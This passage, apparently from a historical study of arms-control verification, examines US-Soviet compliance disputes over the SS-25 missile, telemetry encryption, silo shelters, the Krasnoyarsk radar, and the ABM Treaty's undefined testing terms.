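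Officials in Washington also considered defences that Moscow might use. The SS-13 had no bus, so the Soviets could have claimed that the SS-25, as its descendant, came under the looser limit for missiles without one. The Federation of American Scientists thought the SS-25 would clearly have met that limit, but the Soviets did not pursue the argument, which would have been awkward because the SS-25 did have a bus. The treaty counted a bus as part of throw-weight, so adding one to an old design would have used up some or all of the 5 percent allowance unless the designers made the reentry vehicle lighter.

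Some analysts also proposed reconciling the SS-25 with the treaty by calling it a variant of the SS-24. The limits on the SS-24's size would not take full effect until its 25th launch. Pike and Rich dismissed this too, since Moscow itself maintained that the SS-25 descended from the SS-13.

### How well anyone knew the old missile

Independent analysts also doubted the American figures, which gave the Soviet reply some credibility. Pike and Rich reported that the United States had never obtained complete data on the SS-13's launch-weight or throw-weight. The missile dated from a time of poorer surveillance, and administration officials admitted privately that they knew too little about it to support a direct accusation. Steven Miller's *Salt Shakers* (1985) cited a similar report by the Arms Control Association, which favoured the SALT agreements. That report found that American intelligence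 on the SS-13 was less solid than on newer and more important Soviet missiles.

Miller concluded that the treaty was clear but the evidence was ambiguous, while Time blamed an imprecise definition. Miller was closer to the truth, since nobody disputed what 5 percent meant. But the agreement was at fault as well as the intelligence, because the negotiators had chosen to measure from missiles whose weights they did not record.

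Washington answered that it had gathered better evidence since 1984 and that the difference was far too large to be an error. Two years of SS-25 flights could improve the estimate for the SS-25, but they could not add to the data American ships and radars had recorded on the older missile in the 1960s. The size of the difference was the stronger argument, as an example shows.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose analysts estimate an old missile's throw-weight at 1,000 kg, to within 20 percent, so the true figure could be anywhere from 800 to 1,200 kg. Assume for now that they can measure its successor exactly.

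| Successor's throw-weight (illustrative) | Apparent increase | Increase if the old figure was really 1,200 kg | Increase if it was really 800 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 kg | 5 percent | −12.5 percent | 31 percent |
| 1,250 kg | 25 percent | 4 percent | 56 percent |
| 1,500 kg | 50 percent | 25 percent | 88 percent |

A successor of 1,050 kg appears to be right at the limit, but the analysts cannot tell whether it complies, because it could be an eighth lighter than the old missile or almost a third heavier. Even an apparent increase of 25 percent might comply, but one of 50 percent breaks the rule wherever in the range the true baseline lies. The analysts can be sure of a violation only if the successor exceeds 1,260 kg, which is 5 percent more than the heaviest the old missile could have been. In practice, this raises the rule's tolerance from 5 percent to 26 percent above the estimated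 baseline.

Uncertainty about the new missile weakens the case further. Its true weight could be 15 percent below the 1,500 kg estimate, or 1,275 kg, which is still just over the limit. If it could be 20 percent below, or 1,200 kg, there may have been no increase.

Akhromeyev replied that the United States had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight and overestimated the SS-25's. If only the SS-13 figure was wrong, the true throw-weight would have had to be about 43 percent above the estimate to bring a 50 percent difference within the treaty's limit. If both figures were wrong, errors of less than 20 percent each would have been enough. Outsiders could not rule this out, because the published American figure came without a margin of error. But both errors would have had to be large, and correcting each would have had to help the case of Moscow, which knew the true weights and did not disclose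 them. On the evidence available by 1986, the American charge was probably correct.

By the same reasoning, the half-weight charge was weaker, even though it did not involve the old missile. As another illustration, a reentry vehicle estimated at 450 kg on a missile with an estimated throw-weight of 1,000 kg has a 45 percent share, which breaks the rule. If the reentry vehicle is really 10 percent heavier and the throw-weight 10 percent lower, the share is 55 percent, which is within the rule. With estimates of 40 to 50 percent and data from one flight, the Americans had grounds for suspicion but not much more.

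Pike and Rich thought the United States should have listed which Soviet missiles Moscow could modernise and which it could not. It had done this for one missile, the SS-16, which the Soviet Union promised not to produce, test or deploy. The Soviets also promised not to produce the SS-16's third stage. The Americans had worried that the Soviets could turn the shorter-range SS-20, which used the SS-16's first two stages, into an ICBM by adding the third.

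A list would have kept the Soviets from choosing the SS-13, but there could still have been arguments over evidence, as happened with the SS-16. In 1984 the White House also accused Moscow of a "probable violation" of the SS-16 ban, over activity at Plesetsk, while admitting that it could not reach a definitive conclusion. Less than a year earlier, the Defense Department had told a senator in writing that it did not believe mobile SS-16s were operational there.

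### Coded telemetry

American estimates of throw-weight relied heavily on telemetry. A missile under test usually transmitted on 40 to 60 channels, which carried data such as its speed, acceleration, fuel consumption and the release of its warheads. An eavesdropper could combine channels to work out weights. For example, dividing an engine's thrust by the acceleration it produces gives roughly the mass it is pushing. The country running the test could prevent this calculation by encoding the right channels.

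In a common understanding attached to Article XV of SALT II, the two governments agreed that each could transmit test data, or telemetry, as it liked, "including its encryption". But neither could deliberately deny telemetry to the other "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". American negotiators at the time, and Reagan's officials later, conceded that deciding when denial impeded verification was a "judgment call".

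The CIA and other intelligence agencies had wanted a complete ban. Several considerations worked against one:

- Negotiators argued that the Soviets would never accept it, since Moscow suspected Washington of using verification as an excuse to collect military secrets.
- A ban would also have applied to the United States, which had encrypted tests of some shorter-range missiles and of one single-warhead ICBM.
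- A list of the channels that had to stay open would have revealed what American listening posts could pick up and use.

Secrecy on this last point was so strict that for several years American negotiators could not mention telemetry while they tried to restrict its concealment. According to the Washington Post, the two sides began to discuss it directly only when a Soviet negotiator used the word.

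The Americans tried to use examples to establish what counted as impeding verification. The Soviets had heavily encrypted two tests of the SS-18, on 29 July and 21 December 1978, hiding for the first time data that would help determine throw-weight. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, gave the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a note stating that the encryption in those tests had impeded verification. Dobrynin accepted the note, but Moscow would not directly acknowledge that the same practice would violate the treaty in future. According to the American government, the Soviets agreed at the Vienna summit not to encrypt information about weights and dimensions that the treaty limited. Even so, the Senate staff who reviewed the treaty found "no agreed criteria" for deciding when a denial of telemetry could impede verification.

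Paul Warnke, who led the American delegation before Earle, was comfortable with this. He expected the United States to notice quickly if the Soviets hid something important, and to raise it in the Standing Consultative Commission.

Soviet encryption rose sharply around 1981. The exact level was classified, but Pike and Rich cited reports ranging from 30 to 98 percent, and the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* put it at more than 90 percent for the SS-25. Earle believed the Soviets encrypted more once the Reagan administration had made clear that it would not ratify the treaty. This may explain the increase, but the Soviets had begun encrypting in the mid-1970s. The White House also found that Soviet encryption had broken a legal obligation before 1981, while the treaty was still awaiting ratification.

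Moscow maintained that its encryption did not impede verification, and offered to discuss the matter if Washington would name the channels it needed. American officials declined, saying the Soviets already knew. Pike and Rich thought this was a mistake because, if the Soviets were already blocking the channels, naming them would reveal little and would put pressure on Moscow to open them. The argument is reasonable, but a list would also have told the Soviets which channels the Americans could do without.

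By 1985 the United States was trying another approach, asking the Soviets to stop encrypting altogether or at least to return to their practice when they signed SALT II in June 1979. The second request let the United States identify an acceptable level without revealing why it was acceptable. American experts had judged that they could monitor the treaty given Soviet practice at that date. But the treaty had not frozen encryption at its 1979 level. The instructions in the CIA document came close to saying so when they described the Soviet ability to "change the rules in the middle of the game" as a major shortcoming of the treaty.

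The American complaint was still strong. Both governments had agreed to limit throw-weight, and telemetry was the main way for an outsider to measure it. The White House had usable data from only one SS-25 flight when it made the half-weight charge, which is good evidence that something was impeding verification. Encryption was probably not the only cause, since American surveillance ships were reportedly out of service during at least one of the tests.

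The American charges were also in some tension with each other. In February 1985 the White House said it had "convincing evidence" that the SS-25 was a new type. That August, Gertz (1985) reported in *Soviet Test Coding Stymies U.S. Monitoring Efforts* that coding had prevented the United States from identifying the characteristics of new and modernised Soviet missiles. Both could be true, because encryption can make a measurement worse without preventing it. But the more certain Washington was about the SS-25's throw-weight, the harder it became to show that encryption had prevented verification.

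The two governments never settled either dispute under SALT II. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe the treaty's limits, and in November it deployed one more bomber equipped with cruise missiles than the treaty allowed. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260* gives continuing Soviet noncompliance as the primary reason, and mentions both the new missile and the "almost total encryption" of telemetry. START I, which eventually replaced SALT II, required the two sides to exchange the technical characteristics of their missiles.

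### The shelters over Minuteman silos

The Soviets had made a similar complaint about the American shelters over Minuteman silos, citing the Interim Agreement's ban on deliberate concealment, which SALT II repeated almost word for word. The State Department's account, printed by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, helps explain the Soviet suspicion. Crews had used shelters since 1962, but those built before 1973 covered only 300 or 700 square feet, much less than the later ones. Between four and twelve of the larger shelters were in place at any time.

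Here the Americans defended their use of shelters by its purpose, which was protection against the weather. They made the shelters smaller in 1977, based on the shared view that neither side should use shelters that impeded verification, but the change did not satisfy the Soviets. As with telemetry, both sides agreed that neither should impede the other's verification but disagreed about whether this was happening.

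The complaint became more serious in November 1978, during the SALT II talks. The treaty would set a separate limit on launchers for missiles with MIRVs. The Soviets said they could not tell silos for the Minuteman III, which carried MIRVs, from silos for the Minuteman II, which did not, and that the shelters made it even harder. The Americans gave up the shelters in May 1979 as part of settling this dispute.

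The common understanding that followed made a shelter's purpose irrelevant, but it was not much more precise than the one on telemetry, since it specified no size or number of days. The dispute ended mainly because the Americans had stopped using the shelters. They gave up little more than some protection from the weather, whereas open telemetry would have revealed secrets about the Soviets' newest missiles.

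A Soviet case from the same years ended the same way. Early in 1977 the Americans saw a large net over a test silo that the Soviets were converting, and complained that the net could hide an increase in the silo's dimensions. Moscow answered that the Interim Agreement did not apply to the activity, but later took the net down.

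## An exception that depends on purpose: large radars under the ABM Treaty

SALT II ended the argument about silo shelters by making their purpose irrelevant. Under the ABM Treaty, however, the legality of a large radar could depend on its purpose. The treaty allowed a radar in the middle of Siberia if it was built to track satellites, but prohibited an identical one built to detect incoming missiles. From 1983 to 1989 the two governments disagreed about which of these the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk.

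### Why the treaty limited radars

A missile defence needs radars to find incoming warheads, tell them apart from decoys and guide interceptor missiles to them. Interceptors at the time generally carried no radar transmitters and homed in on signals that ground radars bounced off the target.

A country could deploy interceptors fairly quickly, but large radars took years to build. The Federation of American Scientists described a typical one as a building that could be more than ten storeys tall and as long as a city block. A government might therefore build the radars for a nationwide defence slowly, claiming they had another purpose, and add the interceptors at the last moment. Limits on the radars would give the other side several years' warning. In *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, a July 1988 memorandum to President Reagan, Powell reported that experts in all the agencies considered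 the ban essential to the treaty for this reason.

But the same kind of radar was also useful for early warning and satellite tracking. A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically. From one fixed face, it can cover about 60 degrees to either side and follow hundreds of objects several thousand kilometres away. In practice, early-warning and missile-defence radars did most satellite tracking as a secondary task. In the Federation's analysis, Pike and Rich thought a radar's capability depended less on its size than on its signal-processing computers, which satellites could not photograph.

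### The rules on location, power and purpose

Article I prohibited a nationwide defence and any "base" for one. The State Department (1972) wrote to President Nixon that this could rule out even "ABM-capable radars deployed for other purposes". The treaty allowed missile-defence radars only in the permitted defence areas (Article III) or at test ranges (Article IV). It also barred testing other radars "in an ABM mode", which led to a separate dispute over the radar of the Soviet SA-5 air-defence missile.

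In Article VI(b), each side promised not to deploy early-warning radars in the future except "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". The State Department explained that this would make them less useful for defending points in the interior. The rule reduced warning time only slightly, because a radar cannot detect objects below its horizon and the border is usually the best place for it. The rule did not apply to existing radars, but it ruled out new ones in third countries.

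That still left large radars with other declared uses, such as air defence or air traffic control. In Agreed Statement F, printed in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the two sides promised not to deploy phased-array radars with a "potential" above three million, with some exceptions. Potential meant the average power a radar emits, in watts, multiplied by the area of its antenna, in square metres. A radar that emits 10,000 watts from an antenna of 300 square metres is at the limit.

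The figure came from the Missile Site Radar, the smaller of two large radars the United States was building for its defence area in North Dakota. Another agreed statement recorded that radar's potential as three million "for purposes of the Treaty", so nobody had to know its true power. SALT II, by contrast, later compared new missiles with old ones without recording the old ones' weights.

Outsiders could estimate whether a radar exceeded the limit by measuring its antenna in satellite photographs and, once it was transmitting, working out its power from the signals. These estimates might have been disputed for a radar close to the limit, but Pike and Rich could tell from the size of the Krasnoyarsk building, without waiting for the radar to transmit, that its potential would be far above three million.

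The exceptions were another matter. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, which contains the instructions for the American delegation to a 1988 review of the treaty, lists five permitted uses for a radar above the limit:

| Permitted use | Where the radar could stand | What an outsider had to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | In a permitted defence area | Location |
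| Missile-defence testing | At an agreed test range | Location |
| Early warning | On the national periphery, facing outward | Location and direction |
| Tracking objects in space | Anywhere | Purpose |
| National technical means of verification | Anywhere | Purpose |

A space-tracking radar could have any potential and face in any direction. But this exception lifted only the limit on potential. Article VI(b) still applied to any early-warning radar, so an inland one would have been illegal even if it also tracked satellites. Moscow therefore had to claim that the Krasnoyarsk radar had no early-warning role at all.

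By 1988 the Soviets were proposing to sort radars into types by their technical characteristics. Washington rejected this in its instructions to the American delegation, on the grounds that comparing features visible from outside would give "only ambiguous conclusions" about whether a radar was for missile defence or early warning. It sensibly told the delegation to insist on judging radars in a broader context.

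### Testing the Soviet explanation

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a large radar under construction near the village of Abalakova, north of Krasnoyarsk. Builders had started work several years earlier, but cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed the radar's detection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

Gertz (1985), in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, used a leaked secret report to describe the next exchange in the Standing Consultative Commission. General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, asked the Soviets to stop building until the two sides had resolved the matter. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge groundless and said that the radar was for tracking objects in space and would follow the flights and landings of Soviet manned spacecraft. He also invoked the exception for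 national technical means, saying that the radar would help verify both countries' obligations on the use of outer space.

The radar was more than 700 km from the nearest border, the one with Mongolia, and faced northeast across 4,600 km of Soviet territory. If it was for early warning, it clearly violated Article VI(b). But its position didn't prove that purpose, because the treaty allowed space-tracking radars anywhere. The Americans therefore asked whether a radar with that location and orientation would be useful for tracking objects in space.

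The radar would have been poor at tracking spacecraft. By American calculations, it could not observe Soviet spacecraft entering orbit or landing, although Starodubov had said that observing landings was part of its purpose. It also could not track the first orbit of any satellite launched from Vandenberg, an American base in California. It might detect some satellites in medium and high orbits, but only infrequently, and other Soviet radars were better suited to the task. Pike and Rich doubted much of the American case but agreed on this point. They estimated that the radar could track less than 10 percent of the satellites in orbit, and that its coverage would duplicate that of the large radars at Moscow.

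The angle of the antenna also counted against the Soviet explanation. A phased-array radar works best straight ahead of its face, and the State Department judged that this one pointed at the best angle for watching the horizon, where an early-warning radar has to look. The Soviets replied that the radar's "electrical axis" would differ from its physical one, meaning it would steer its beam upwards. The radar could do that, but this does not explain why the designers of a radar meant only for space tracking would have aimed it at the horizon.

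The radar also resembled others that the Soviets had described as early-warning radars. This was weaker evidence, because countries commonly used radars of this type to track satellites too, and the United States had built at least one mainly for that purpose. Stronger evidence was the finding, in the secret report quoted by Gertz, that the Krasnoyarsk radar filled "the last remaining gap" in Soviet coverage against incoming missiles. In 1984 the Reagan administration considered the radar "almost certainly" a violation, and in February 1985 it dropped the qualification.

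### Doubts about what the radar was for

The radar was badly placed for early warning too. In March 1984, Pike and Rich suggested calling it a "late warning radar" instead. The radar was more than 5,000 km from the Bering Sea, so a missile fired from a submarine there at a target in eastern Siberia would have stayed below its horizon for the whole flight. A radar at Tiksi, on the Arctic coast, would have given several more minutes' warning of an attack over the North Pole.

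American officials had noticed the same problem. The secret report put the loss at six minutes compared with a site on the northeastern border, and Gertz wrote that it ruled out early warning as the radar's purpose. But Ellis had told the Soviets that the radar filled a gap in their early-warning coverage. In a letter attached to Powell's memorandum, twenty senators cited the lost six minutes as a sign that the radar was really meant to direct a missile defence of nearby ICBM bases.

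Pike and Rich did not think the Krasnoyarsk radar suited missile defence either. Its single face pointed towards the northern Pacific, and it was hundreds of kilometres from the missile bases it was supposed to protect. By contrast, the Missile Site Radars planned for the American Safeguard system had four faces each and stood beside the places they were to defend. The Soviets had also made no attempt to hide the Krasnoyarsk radar, and were not building the other radars that a nationwide defence would need.

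Their own theory was that the radar would guide weapons against satellites passing over Soviet territory. The Soviet Union had been testing a heat-seeking anti-satellite weapon since 1976, with one qualified success in six attempts, and a powerful ground radar could have helped with a replacement for it. The treaty allowed radars for tracking satellites, whatever the purpose of the tracking. Until 1975 the United States had used its own phased-array radars in a network for attacking satellites.

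If this theory was right, the radar was probably legal. The United States argued largely by elimination that, because the radar was of little use for tracking spacecraft, it must be for early warning or missile defence, both of which the treaty prohibited at that location. But the radar could also have been for anti-satellite warfare, which the space-tracking exception covered. The Federation concluded that the dispute was about how to interpret Soviet intentions, which neither photographs nor calculations could prove.

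But the theory was wrong. Pike and Rich had considered a simpler explanation, that the Soviets wanted a site near a railway and away from the permafrost, but dismissed it because the Soviets had plenty of experience building in the Arctic. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) cites two former Soviet experts who confirmed that the Defence Ministry and the General Staff had chosen the inland site for an early-warning radar mainly to save money. Outsiders on both sides of the argument had assumed that the Soviets would put a radar where it worked best, so they looked for a purpose that suited the location. As late as September 1987, the Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* reported that nobody in the United States knew why the Soviets had built it, when two smaller radars elsewhere could have done the same work legally.

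### How the dispute ended

Soviet officials were franker among themselves. In a note of 24 December 1986, Katayev, an arms-control specialist on the Communist Party's central staff, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) (Katayev 1986). He explained that its antenna faced the interior to watch for missile attacks from the northeast. He also wrote that the Americans disputed Moscow's "numerous explanations" about space.

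Moscow stood by those explanations in public for almost three more years. Meanwhile, it failed to convince even Americans who favoured the treaty. Paul Warnke, Carter's former chief arms negotiator, told Congress that the radar was a violation, and Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the ABM Treaty, said so in print.

At the August 1988 review of the treaty, the Americans demanded that the Soviets demolish the radar's buildings and blow up the foundations. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) declared that new agreements on strategic arms would be impossible while the radar existed. It also threatened to declare a "material breach", which under international law would have let the United States suspend some or all of the treaty. Reagan's advisers had split over whether to declare one. Most thought the radar qualified, but no agency wanted to suspend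 any part of the treaty, and opponents of a declaration feared that making one without a response would look weak.

The Soviets offered to dismantle the radar if the United States agreed to a period in which neither side would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. According to a 1988 State Department record, Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, also proposed turning the site into an international space centre, which would have given it the purpose the Soviets had officially claimed for it.

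In September 1989 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to President Bush that the Soviet Union would take the radar down without conditions. Shevardnadze told US Secretary of State James Baker that it had been an early-warning radar all along. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament on 23 October that a station "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids" had openly violated the treaty, and that the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters". The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported the first evidence of dismantling in late May 1990, nearly seven years after the satellite photographs.

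Soviet officials used the space-tracking exception to excuse this breach, but the exception did not cause it. Katayev had no difficulty applying Article VI(b), and there is no sign that anyone in Moscow built the radar because they had misread the treaty. The exception may have made the decision easier, because it gave the planners a legal description to use if the Americans complained. Any radar of this kind could track some satellites, so Arms Control Wonk calls the cover story "not entirely false", which was part of its value.

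Without the exception, a satellite photograph and a map would have been enough to show a violation in 1983. But both countries wanted large radars for watching satellites and each other's missile tests, so they were unlikely to give up the exception. Pike and Rich suggested a rule that relied less on purpose. Neither side would in future deploy a radar above the limit if it was of a type tested in an ABM mode, except for permitted early warning or missile defence. Space tracking would no longer have excused such a radar, although the rule would have exempted the one at Krasnoyarsk. They also proposed notice and consultation before either side deployed any radar with a potential above three million. Consultation would not have revealed a radar's true purpose, but if it had been required in the 1970s, Moscow would have had to defend its choice of site before spending years on construction,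 while the plan was still easy to change.

### Soviet and Russian complaints about American radars

The Soviet Union made several complaints, of varying merit, about American radars. The first concerned a phased-array radar on Shemya Island, at the western end of the Aleutian chain in Alaska. The United States began building it in 1973, and in 1975 the Soviets suggested that it was a missile-defence radar in a prohibited place. The Americans answered that it was for national technical means, space tracking and early warning. In a report printed by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, the State Department said it believed this answer had removed any Soviet concern. The United States was relying on the same two purpose-based exceptions that Starodubov later invoked. But Shemya is on the edge of American territory, so the American case did not depend on purpose alone.

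In October 1978 the Soviets objected to PAVE PAWS, a pair of phased-array radars that the United States was building in Massachusetts and California to detect submarine-launched missiles. They argued that these radars, together with others in the United States, could form a base for a nationwide defence. The Americans replied that the radars were for early warning and, secondarily, space tracking, and supplied supporting technical information. The Soviets "took note" of this reply.

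The Soviet Union complained again when the United States began building two more PAVE PAWS radars, in Georgia and Texas. Each covered 240 degrees. A radar on a straight coast has 180 degrees of sea in front of it, so at least 60 degrees of that coverage would be over its own country. *Time* argued that the Soviet complaint was weak because the radars were on the periphery, as the treaty required. But Article VI(b) also required them to face outward, and Pike and Rich doubted that these two entirely did. Pike and Rich also found the radars very similar in performance to the Perimeter Acquisition Radars planned for the American missile defence of the 1960s.

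Under the 1988 instructions, the American delegation was to reply that the treaty did not mention coverage and that wide coverage kept down the number of sites. It was not to compare PAVE PAWS with PARCS, the surviving Perimeter Acquisition Radar in North Dakota. The reply about coverage was correct, since the negotiators had not specified how much of a radar's view had to be outward. Pike and Rich wanted the two sides to agree on a figure. But a radar whose coverage is mostly over the sea is very different from one whose coverage extends across 4,600 km of its own country.

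The Soviet complaint about Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in England, was harder to answer. The United States had early-warning radars at both sites before 1972, and in the 1980s it began replacing them with phased-array radars. Article VI(b) allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's own periphery. The State Department argued that the treaty had exempted the two sites, not just the equipment there in 1972, so replacing the equipment was not a new "deployment". It pointed out that neither side had proposed any limit on modernising existing early-warning radars. It also accused Moscow of inconsistency because the Soviets claimed a right to modernise their own early-warning system with phased-array radars.

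The last argument was weak, because the treaty expressly allowed new Soviet early-warning radars on the Soviet periphery. The State Department's 1972 explanation did not help much either, since it covered only "existing" radars. The Soviets had the better case on the wording, because it is hard to argue that building a new and different radar is not deploying one. The American argument from purpose was better. The negotiators had wanted to keep large radars out of each country's interior while preserving early warning, and the new radars at Thule and Fylingdales did not conflict with either aim.

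The Soviets wanted to trade Krasnoyarsk for these two radars, but the American delegation had orders to refuse. In 1989 Gorbachev offered to give up Krasnoyarsk unconditionally, and the American radars stayed in place.

In 2000 Russia complained about another American-built radar abroad, at Vardø in northern Norway, 60 km from the Russian border. The United States had tested it in California in 1995 before it went to Norway's military intelligence service. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says U.S. Radar Violates ABM Treaty* reports that the United States and Norway said the radar tracked debris in orbit. A Russian general replied that such a radar belonged near the equator, and Theodore Postol, an MIT missile-defence expert, agreed. Russia was now arguing, as the Americans had about Krasnoyarsk, that the radar's location did not fit its declared purpose. The general made the same comparison, calling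 it "especially outrageous" after the American demands of the 1980s.

The debris explanation was hard to believe as a full account, and Norway's defence minister declined to discuss the radar's role in intelligence. The Russian Defence Ministry alleged that the radar spied on Russian missile tests, but that would not by itself have broken the treaty, which did not limit radars for national technical means. To prove a violation, Russia needed to show that the radar was part of a missile defence. Postol thought that its data on warheads and decoys could help the United States build one, but even he said only that the radar violated the treaty's spirit. An American defence official denied that it was, or would become, part of any missile defence. Two years later the United States withdrew from the treaty, which made the legal question moot.

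## Undefined words in the ABM Treaty: "tested in an ABM mode", "develop" and "component"

The Krasnoyarsk dispute was about the purpose of a new radar, but the ABM Treaty also restricted what each side could do with equipment it had legally built for something else. An anti-aircraft missile might, with enough improvement, hit an incoming warhead, and each country worried that the other would secretly turn its air defences into missile defences. Each side therefore promised in Article VI(a) not to give non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars the "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles", and not to test them "in an ABM mode". The treaty did not define either phrase.

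The words "tested in an ABM mode" also appeared in Article II, which defined the equipment the treaty limited. An interceptor counted as an ABM missile if a country had built and deployed it for that role, or if it was of a type tested in an ABM mode. Similar rules covered launchers and radars. A few tests could therefore make a whole type of air-defence weapon count as ABM equipment, including weapons already deployed in places where the treaty allowed no missile defence.

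On 7 April 1972 the American delegation set out its own definition, printed in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*. It gave these examples of a test in an ABM mode:

- A launcher fires an ABM interceptor.
- A missile flies against a target that follows the path of a strategic missile, flies during an ABM test at the same range, or flies higher than it would need to for hitting aircraft.
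- A radar takes measurements on such a target during reentry, or takes measurements during an ABM test at the same range.

The delegation exempted radars used for "range safety or instrumentation", which means protecting people near a test and recording how the test missile flies. It wanted a common understanding, but the Soviets did not adopt its criteria, so the statement remained unilateral. The Soviets did accept a similar exemption. On 5 May they stated that the treaty did not limit the use of non-ABM radars for range safety or instrumentation, and the delegations recorded this in a common understanding about test ranges.

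### The SA-5 radar

In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence concluded that a radar belonging to the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system, had tracked strategic missiles during test flights. According to the State Department's account, printed by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, the Soviets might have been using the radar to take precise measurements of their own missiles, starting to upgrade the SA-5 for missile defence, or collecting data for a new system. A radar tracking a warhead looks much the same in all these cases.

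The department did not think the SA-5 was close to becoming a missile defence. That would have taken many more tests of a different kind and visible changes to the rest of the system, which never appeared. Graybeal nevertheless put the SA-5 first among the eight American complaints and called it one of the most delicate and potentially most damaging. He defended the time Washington took to raise it, telling the senators that a complaint was like a chess move and that officials had to think several moves ahead, including about America's own programmes. The commission heard its first compliance complaints at a special session early in 1975.

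The Soviets answered that they had not tested any air-defence radar in an ABM mode, and that the treaty did not limit the use of other radars for instrumentation. According to Graybeal, they mentioned the American statement of 1972, which "may have hurt us", but Buchheim said they tended to describe their conduct in terms that fitted the American statements without referring to them. Either way, the exemption for instrumentation radars gave them a good answer, because tracking a descending warhead at a test range met the American description of an ABM test but is also what an instrumentation radar does.

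The tracking stopped soon after the United States raised the issue. US officials never established what it had been for, and the Soviet Union never admitted to a violation.

A related case concerned the word "current" in the treaty's provision allowing ABM equipment at "current" test ranges outside the permitted defence areas. In April 1972 the Americans listed the ranges they knew of, including only one in the Soviet Union, at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. The Soviets neither confirmed nor corrected the list, and replied that each side could identify the other's ranges by its own technical means. In October 1975 they installed a new ABM radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, where their long-range test missiles landed. When the Americans asked about it, the Soviets said that Kamchatka had already been a range in 1972, which was plausible because an older ABM radar stood there. They then confirmed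 that these were their only two ABM ranges, giving the Americans the agreed list they had wanted in 1972.

### The definition of 1978

On 1 November 1978 the US and Soviet commissioners, Buchheim and Ustinov, initialled an agreed statement on testing in an ABM mode. Buchheim explained how it applied to radars (*Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*, 1978), and Ustinov read out a matching text (*Statement by Commissioner Ustinov*, 1978). The two texts now exempted a radar only if its owner had "constructed and used" it solely as instrumentation equipment. An SA-5 radar would not have qualified because it was built for air defence.

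The commissioners also set rules on where instrumentation radars could be located. A phased-array instrumentation radar with a potential above three million, the limit described earlier for large radars, could stand only at an ABM test range. A less powerful one that measured strategic missiles could stand either there or where test missiles came down, and one that did not measure them could stand anywhere. The commissioners agreed that a missile merely passing through a radar's field of view did not count as tracking. They left further ambiguities to the Standing Consultative Commission.

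These rules made the exemption much harder to abuse, because an outsider could check a radar's type and location more easily than its operators' intentions. However, the public could not easily follow the argument. As late as 2000, the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* described the agreed statement's specific provisions as classified, although FAS's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Texts* lists the statement among the published documents.

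The Americans still had complaints about air-defence equipment that operated during missile tests. In June 1985 the Standing Consultative Commission (1985) approved a simpler rule. Neither side would launch a strategic missile towards an ABM test range, or an ABM interceptor from it, while air-defence components there were operating. An observer needed to know only whether the launch and the air-defence activity had happened at the same time. The rule did not settle the argument about past conduct. In the undated *Letter from Steve Symms to the President*, Symms, a senator hostile to Soviet claims of compliance, asked for Washington's finding on concurrent testing to be changed from "highly probable" violation to "violation".

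### Graybeal's case for general wording

Graybeal thought the negotiators had been right not to put numbers on "tested in an ABM mode". He told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations in 1979 that numerical limits could encourage the other side to "design around" them, whereas general language often left more room to challenge its activities. If the treaty had banned tests above a certain altitude, for example, the Soviets could have tested just below it and had a complete legal defence.

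But he also said that clear definitions accepted by both sides were "essential" to avoiding misunderstandings, and that the two sides had to agree on what they were limiting and by how much.

The two points are compatible because they apply to different kinds of rule. When a treaty limits a category of objects, its parties need to know which objects belong to it before they spend years building them, and with the SS-19 they did not. General wording suits a ban on conduct when a government has little legitimate reason to come close to violating it and can easily stop if the other side objects. The SA-5 case fits this description fairly well. The Soviets presumably had other ways to measure their test missiles, and they did not have to dismantle anything to stop using the SA-5 for this purpose.

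General wording is less useful when the accused government values the disputed activity. Graybeal also praised the loose language on concealing telemetry, but when Soviet encryption rose in the 1980s, the United States had no agreed standard to judge it by. In the SA-5 case, the lack of a precise limit allowed American officials to object without proving that the Soviets had crossed one, but it also allowed the Soviets to deny a violation.

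The United States applied a compromise between a number and a general phrase to its own programmes. In 1972 John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told the Senate that a test of an air-defence interceptor should not involve a target faster than 2 km/s or an interception above 40 km. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials did not treat every test outside this "Foster Box" as a violation, but used the figures to decide which tests needed closer legal review. Designers have less reason to stop just short of a number used this way, because staying below it is not a complete defence. The Soviets had not agreed to this practice.

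### Two readings of the ban on space weapons

The next dispute over the treaty's wording began in Washington after President Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1983, a research programme on missile defence that included lasers and other weapons in space. Article V barred both sides from developing, testing or deploying ABM systems or components that were sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based. Agreed Statement D dealt with systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, that might one day replace interceptors, launchers or radars. If anyone created such systems, "specific limitations" on them would be subject to discussion and agreement.

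In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced that earlier officials had misread the treaty. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had concluded that Article V covered only the kinds of technology that existed in 1972. In his reading, weapons based on new principles came under Statement D alone, so the United States could develop and test them in space but not deploy them without Soviet agreement.

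| Activity | Traditional reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a space-based system that uses 1972 technology | Banned | Banned |
| Testing a space-based laser | Banned | Allowed |
| Testing a fixed laser on land | Allowed | Allowed |
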